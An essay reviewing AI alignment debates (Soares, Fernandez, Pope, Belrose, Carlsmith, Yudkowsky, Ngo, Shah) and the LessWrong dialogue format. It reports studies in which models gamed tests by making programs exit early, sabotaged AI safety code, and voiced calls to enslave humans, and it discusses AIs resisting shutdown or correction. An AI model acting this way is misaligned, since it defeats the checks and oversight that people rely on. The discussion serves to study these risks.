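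*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues the opposite. It compares alignment to building the first steam-powered vehicle when you have seen only steam-powered water pumps, have never heard of brakes, and will die if you get anything wrong. Builders of real steam engines could learn from their wrecks. In the essay's scenario, a developer successfully aligns an AI that is not quite powerful enough to kill everyone, but the fatal mistake comes with a later AI. The disagreement is largely about whether the dangerous failures will resemble the earlier, survivable ones. If they do, ordinary engineering has a good chance of succeeding; otherwise, practice on weaker systems helps less, and the calculation that allows no second attempts is closer to the truth.

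### Alien drives and human text

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on what an AI's drives would be like. They argued that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives that happened to lead to well-rewarded behavior in training. In their view, such an AI would most want a world that is worthless to people, and a superintelligent one could create it.

Carlsmith answered them in a December 2025 talk. He worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but was speaking for himself. He began with Pope's contrast between training and evolution. On this view, a model trained on human text already has concepts of goodness, badness and many kinds of human character, and these concepts could become motives.

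Carlsmith also had more evidence than Pope had in 2023. Researchers had found many interpretable features inside networks, and companies had produced fairly reasonable assistants without enormous trouble. He complained that some people had become more worried in 2023 when Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved bizarrely, but not less worried when later assistants behaved well. He still found it plausible that AIs would have alien motives. One OpenAI model, reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions".

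He then asked what would follow if the motives were alien. An alien mind will behave strangely in some situations, but it causes disaster only if it behaves strangely in the situations that matter, and does so by seizing power. Image classifiers can mistake a gorilla for a school bus after changes to the picture that wouldn't fool a person. That makes them alien in a sense, but it doesn't mean they fail on ordinary photographs.

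Carlsmith thought the book's argument applied best to an AI that would rule the universe, a job he would not trust a human with either. He wanted developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely, or that refuse to take part in wrongdoing but do not resist shutdown. He admitted this is difficult, since an AI that tenaciously pursues almost any long-term outcome has a reason to avoid correction. But he knew of no good argument that small flaws in an AI's values would destroy its willingness to accept correction.

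This weakens the calculation from the chat more than the point about human concepts does. Soares's 33 knobs all had to be right, but an assistant that accepts correction may need far fewer to be right. A reader of one of Yudkowsky's later stories made a similar point with Newton's theory of gravity, which is slightly wrong but good enough to land on the moon. However, physicists know roughly where Newton's theory fails, while nobody yet knows even roughly when a model would stop obeying.

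### Experiments on motives and behavior

Jan Betley and colleagues gave some evidence on whether training leads to humanlike values in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

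In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become broadly misaligned. So the code alone did not cause the change, and the model was sensitive to whether the assistant was deceiving someone. This supports Carlsmith's view that training acts on humanlike concepts, though in the main experiment it made the model resemble a human villain. The results tell us less about what that model wanted, because most of its answers were not misaligned and writing about enslaving people is different from trying to do it.

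Experiments like this are often called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists find easy to study. As Transformer notes, many early demonstrations of misalignment came from such artificial settings. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study closer to ordinary practice. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks where they knew cheating was possible. For example, the model could make a program exit early so that every test appeared to have passed.

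The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they changed the instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this training, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

Here two models learned the same trick for the same reward but developed very different dispositions, much as Soares would have predicted. But the difference depended on whether cheating counted as wrong, which is a very human distinction. The result also fits Pope's advice not to reward bad actions, and shows how a developer can reward them by mistake. The sabotage is better evidence about motives than a disturbing answer would be, because the model acted against the purpose of its task. It still doesn't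 show that one stable goal caused all the model's misbehavior.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger accepted that models can become misaligned through cheating during training, and that changing the instructions can help. But he did not think researchers had yet encountered the reasons to expect alignment to be hard. The misaligned characters they had seen so far were easy for people to recognize as misaligned.

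## The published chat as a way to map a disagreement

Soares and Fernandez published the chat itself, split up under five headings, instead of writing an essay about what they had learned from each other. LessWrong had started encouraging its users to publish conversations a few months earlier. The headings give the topics, and a couple of them state a view, such as that people could probably fix the alignment problem but likely won't. A reader has to work through the conversation to find out where the two men agreed.

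### LessWrong's dialogue feature

In the fall of 2023, *Announcing Dialogues* opened a new kind of post to everyone on the site. Only invited people can write in a dialogue, but anyone can read it. The announcement's author hoped the format would get people to explain their views in more depth, because it is easier to explain something to a particular person than to whoever might read it. Readers would get detail that the author normally picked up only by overhearing people talk.

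The editor works like a shared Google document. Each person sees what the other is typing and can start a reply before the other finishes, as long as they let the other publish first. Afterwards they can cut small talk and tidy their own words, but changes to a partner's words appear as suggestions for the partner to accept or reject. Oliver Habryka, who worked on the site, advised partners who know each other well to begin with a summary of a past disagreement, and strangers to begin with questions. He recommended publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and then continuing, so that people could see whether anyone was interested before putting in more time.

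Soares was not the only person in his circle who had trouble with Pope's arguments. In the comments, Habryka listed topics he wanted to discuss himself, including Pope's criticism of the evolution analogy and the sharp left turn, which he said he had been "bouncing off". He thought Pope made some valid points that didn't touch the main reasons for his own view, even though Pope seemed to be writing for people with opinions like Habryka's. He wanted to debate the criticism with someone who thought he should spend more time on it.

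A reader who offered to discuss the basic case for AI risk said a dialogue would work better if the partners didn't start too far apart. That is probably true, but it also means the people most likely to talk are not the ones whose disagreement most needs explaining.

Other readers worried about keeping the whole conversation in a single thread. If one person makes several points and the other answers each one, the messages soon get very long, and both people start summarizing some arguments and ignoring others. One reader suggested letting a conversation split into branches. Another pointed out that people often want to answer several branches with one comment, so the branches would have to merge again.

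The site's developers also tried to help people find dialogue partners. *New LessWrong feature* introduced a page where users could tick the names of people they would like to talk to, and ticks stayed hidden unless they were mutual. The page listed the people whose writing each user had upvoted most over the previous 18 months and showed how often the user had agreed or disagreed with them. It could suggest someone you respect and disagree with, but not someone whose writing you had given up on.

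The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, also added the feature in November 2023, for a week of debates about where to donate. On LessWrong, few people seem to have learned to use it. Only 20% of respondents to the 2023 survey knew how to make a dialogue, despite heavy promotion by the site's team, according to the prediction-market question *In the 2024 LessWrong survey, what percentage of respondents will know how to make a dialogue?*

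People have kept publishing conversations there anyway. In a more recent one, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a speaker describes three successive views on the question that divided Soares and Pope. From 1999 to 2012, the speaker thought that an AI that was superhuman at every kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality. From 2016 to 2023, systems like AlphaZero seemed to show that an AI could have strategic skill without moral skill. The speaker now thinks this is possible in principle, but that the most efficient way to acquire strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier. An essay would normally defend only the last view, but someone trying to understand the disagreement may learn more from seeing what changed the speaker's mind.

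### Asking the authors or asking a friend

Under the Soares–Fernandez chat, one critic asked why Soares hadn't simply read “AI is easy to control”, which the critic called very well written, and talked to its authors. The question was fair, because Soares had admitted to only skimming the post.

Another reader, who was careful not to speak for Soares, had done much the same thing. This reader had read the essay, struggled with it several times, and did not expect a direct conversation with Pope or Belrose to be productive. Talking to friends had helped more, though many of them had found the essay just as hard, and the reader compared the result to blind men groping around an elephant. The reader also admitted to being nowhere near passing an ideological Turing test, which requires stating an opponent's view so well that its holders take you for one of them.

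Someone else thought they could pass that test for both authors and still had interesting disagreements with them. They offered to join dialogues if people were genuinely trying to understand each other. Another commenter suspected a gap in background. Belrose had a tweet-length argument against deceptive AI that would convince someone who had read a standard deep learning textbook but not LessWrong. The commenter thought people worried about AI should at least understand why such a reader would find the argument compelling, whether or not it is right.

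One reader who found Pope and Belrose "incredibly clear" suggested that another reader's trouble with their essay might come from motivated reasoning. The first reader had noticed that valid criticisms of their own views were harder to understand at first. The second reader doubted that this was the cause, while granting that it was hard to rule out, and asked people not to psychoanalyze them. People have a reason to hide their confusion if admitting it leads others to dissect their motives. The second reader later apologized in case they had overreacted, and another commenter thanked them for admitting their confusion.

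Another comment is better evidence on whether discomfort at being wrong makes writing seem difficult. The commenter agreed slightly more with Pope than with Belrose, but found Pope's writing unclear and Belrose's clear. If discomfort were the cause, this reader should have had more trouble with Belrose. The same commenter said that understanding a very different view involves guessing what the writer means, going back to check, revising the guess, and repeating the process, sometimes for days. A friend who has already done this can save you most of the work.

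The friend may get something wrong without anyone in the conversation being able to tell. Pope could have corrected the chat's misdescription of shards on the spot, but a commenter corrected it afterwards instead. Only someone who holds a view can judge an ideological Turing test of it, so the chat doesn't show how well Fernandez would have done on one.

How much this matters depends on what the chat was about. The critic assumed it was about the essay, but Fernandez didn't think he or Soares had seen it that way. Fernandez was the best source on his own change of mind, and reading the essay would not have been a substitute for his account. But the critic's assumption was natural, because the chat appeared within weeks of the essay and its opening note mentioned the Pope and Belrose camp. A sentence at the top explaining what the chat was about could have prevented the misunderstanding.

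### Intuitions without caveats

One reader found most of the chat convoluted and thought it had made little progress. The reader complained that the two men agreed early on that alignment by default was very unlikely, yet this point "somehow took most of the conversation".

The complaint seems mostly right, though people can agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Soares was looking for a difference in their reasons, which is worth finding because new evidence could change one man's view much more than the other's.

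Another reader defended the chat on different grounds. Two people writing for each other leave out caveats and take a lot for granted, which makes a chat frustrating to respond to. But this style also brings out hunches that rarely make it into essays because they are hard to formalize. The reader thought the objections to Fernandez's extreme odds would have been fairer against an essay by a single author, and offered to bet that Fernandez had always distinguished between an argument that seemed robust and the odds he would actually have bet at. A reply, apparently from Fernandez, said he had meant "the reasonable thing other people knew I meant".

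In an earlier conversation with another researcher, Ege Erdil, Fernandez put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60% or 70%, or maybe higher, if people build artificial general intelligence. They were discussing a post by Katja Grace, who also studies AI risk, that argued against the usual case for expecting catastrophe. Fernandez's figure allows for deliberate attempts at alignment, so it isn't an estimate of how likely alignment is by default. Still, it is an ordinary probability, which suggests that he didn't usually treat 2^-10000 as a forecast.

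The talk with Erdil also shows that two people can make progress without a moderator. Grace had argued that human faces are complicated too, yet machine learning produces convincing ones, so the complexity of human values need not prevent it from learning them. Erdil objected that a face generator might produce something monstrous once in a quadrillion attempts and nobody would care, whereas a single error by a very powerful AI could be a disaster. Fernandez restated the objection by saying that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly but can't judge every action in the world that way. For example, a diamond may appear to still be in a room when it is gone. Erdil agreed that this was an important difference between the two tasks.

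They had a specific analogy to examine, and Fernandez kept restating Erdil's points and asking whether he had them right. He also didn't know that anyone would publish the conversation, which may have made it easier for him to think aloud. He consented to publication later.

### The MIRI conversations of 2021

Two years before his chat with Fernandez, Soares moderated a more elaborate series of conversations. The first, between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, began on the chat service Discord in September 2021. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, and they argued directly. Ngo and Soares also wrote summaries as the discussion went on. The published version includes those summaries and the full chat, with small corrections and some reordering, which the editors marked with extra timestamps.

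Ngo first suggested that AIs would eventually do most of the work of alignment. Yudkowsky replied that this would require AI in extremely dangerous territory, such as modeling human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux, a point on which his overall view depended. He asked why it was so dangerous, suggesting that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the world.

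Yudkowsky answered that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought that proving theorems similarly had more in common with manipulating people than Ngo realized. He accepted that a system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorizing a vast number of shallow patterns and searching very widely, but he denied that helping with alignment was anything like that.

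Yudkowsky and Ngo then narrowed the question to how capable the system would be. Yudkowsky thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were about as clever as a village idiot, provided Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. When Ngo asked what science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining that to anyone.

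This map is more useful than the one the 2023 chat produced, because it identifies the tasks and levels of ability each man had in mind. Language models have since made dramatic progress in mathematics without taking over the world. Ngo had asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled that out, and Yudkowsky had answered that it ruled out very little. So the progress fits Ngo's expectation better but doesn't refute Yudkowsky. Readers can see this because Ngo asked the question in public.

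The format had its own problems. Yudkowsky came with points to make and Ngo came with questions, so Yudkowsky sometimes looked evasive when he just planned to answer later. He also asked people not to describe anything he said as his "main" argument, because he chose what to emphasize based on the other person's doubts and would have given someone else different arguments.

The final conversation in the series, between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, shows why this request mattered. Shah had summarized the earlier debate for a newsletter and sent a draft to both debaters to check. Yudkowsky objected to the draft's reference to his "main argument". He also objected to its claim that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain an AI's goals, because this excluded other possible solutions. He preferred to say that we should expect catastrophe by default.

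Ngo also corrected Shah's summary. Shah had written that Ngo wanted to use "narrow" AI, but Ngo meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including quite general ones. He also didn't think narrow systems were harmless, since plenty of people would be willing to use them to do things that could destroy the world. When Yudkowsky called a position in the summary implausible, Ngo asked whether he meant the position itself or Shah's account of it, and Yudkowsky said he meant the position.

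Shah and Yudkowsky then returned to the idea that AI could help with alignment. Yudkowsky distinguished an AI smart enough to produce a complete solution, one that helps with literature reviews, and one that researchers train to translate a network's internal numbers into human language. He considered the first deadly and the second useless. Shah had the third in mind. Yudkowsky had always expected people to try that, but did not think it would be enough. If it worked, researchers might see more clearly that a system was planning to kill them and still have no way to stop it. Shah agreed that the distinctions were useful, but said none of this was the crux of their disagreement.

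Soares and Fernandez could have borrowed the step of sending a summary to the people it describes. Pope and Belrose could then have marked where Fernandez's account differed from theirs, without sitting through a debate. Asking each man for his probabilities before and after the chat would also have helped, since readers can't tell from a transcript alone whether anyone changed their mind. An earlier conversation with Pope had shifted Fernandez's views, and readers of the chat know about it only from what Fernandez told Soares.
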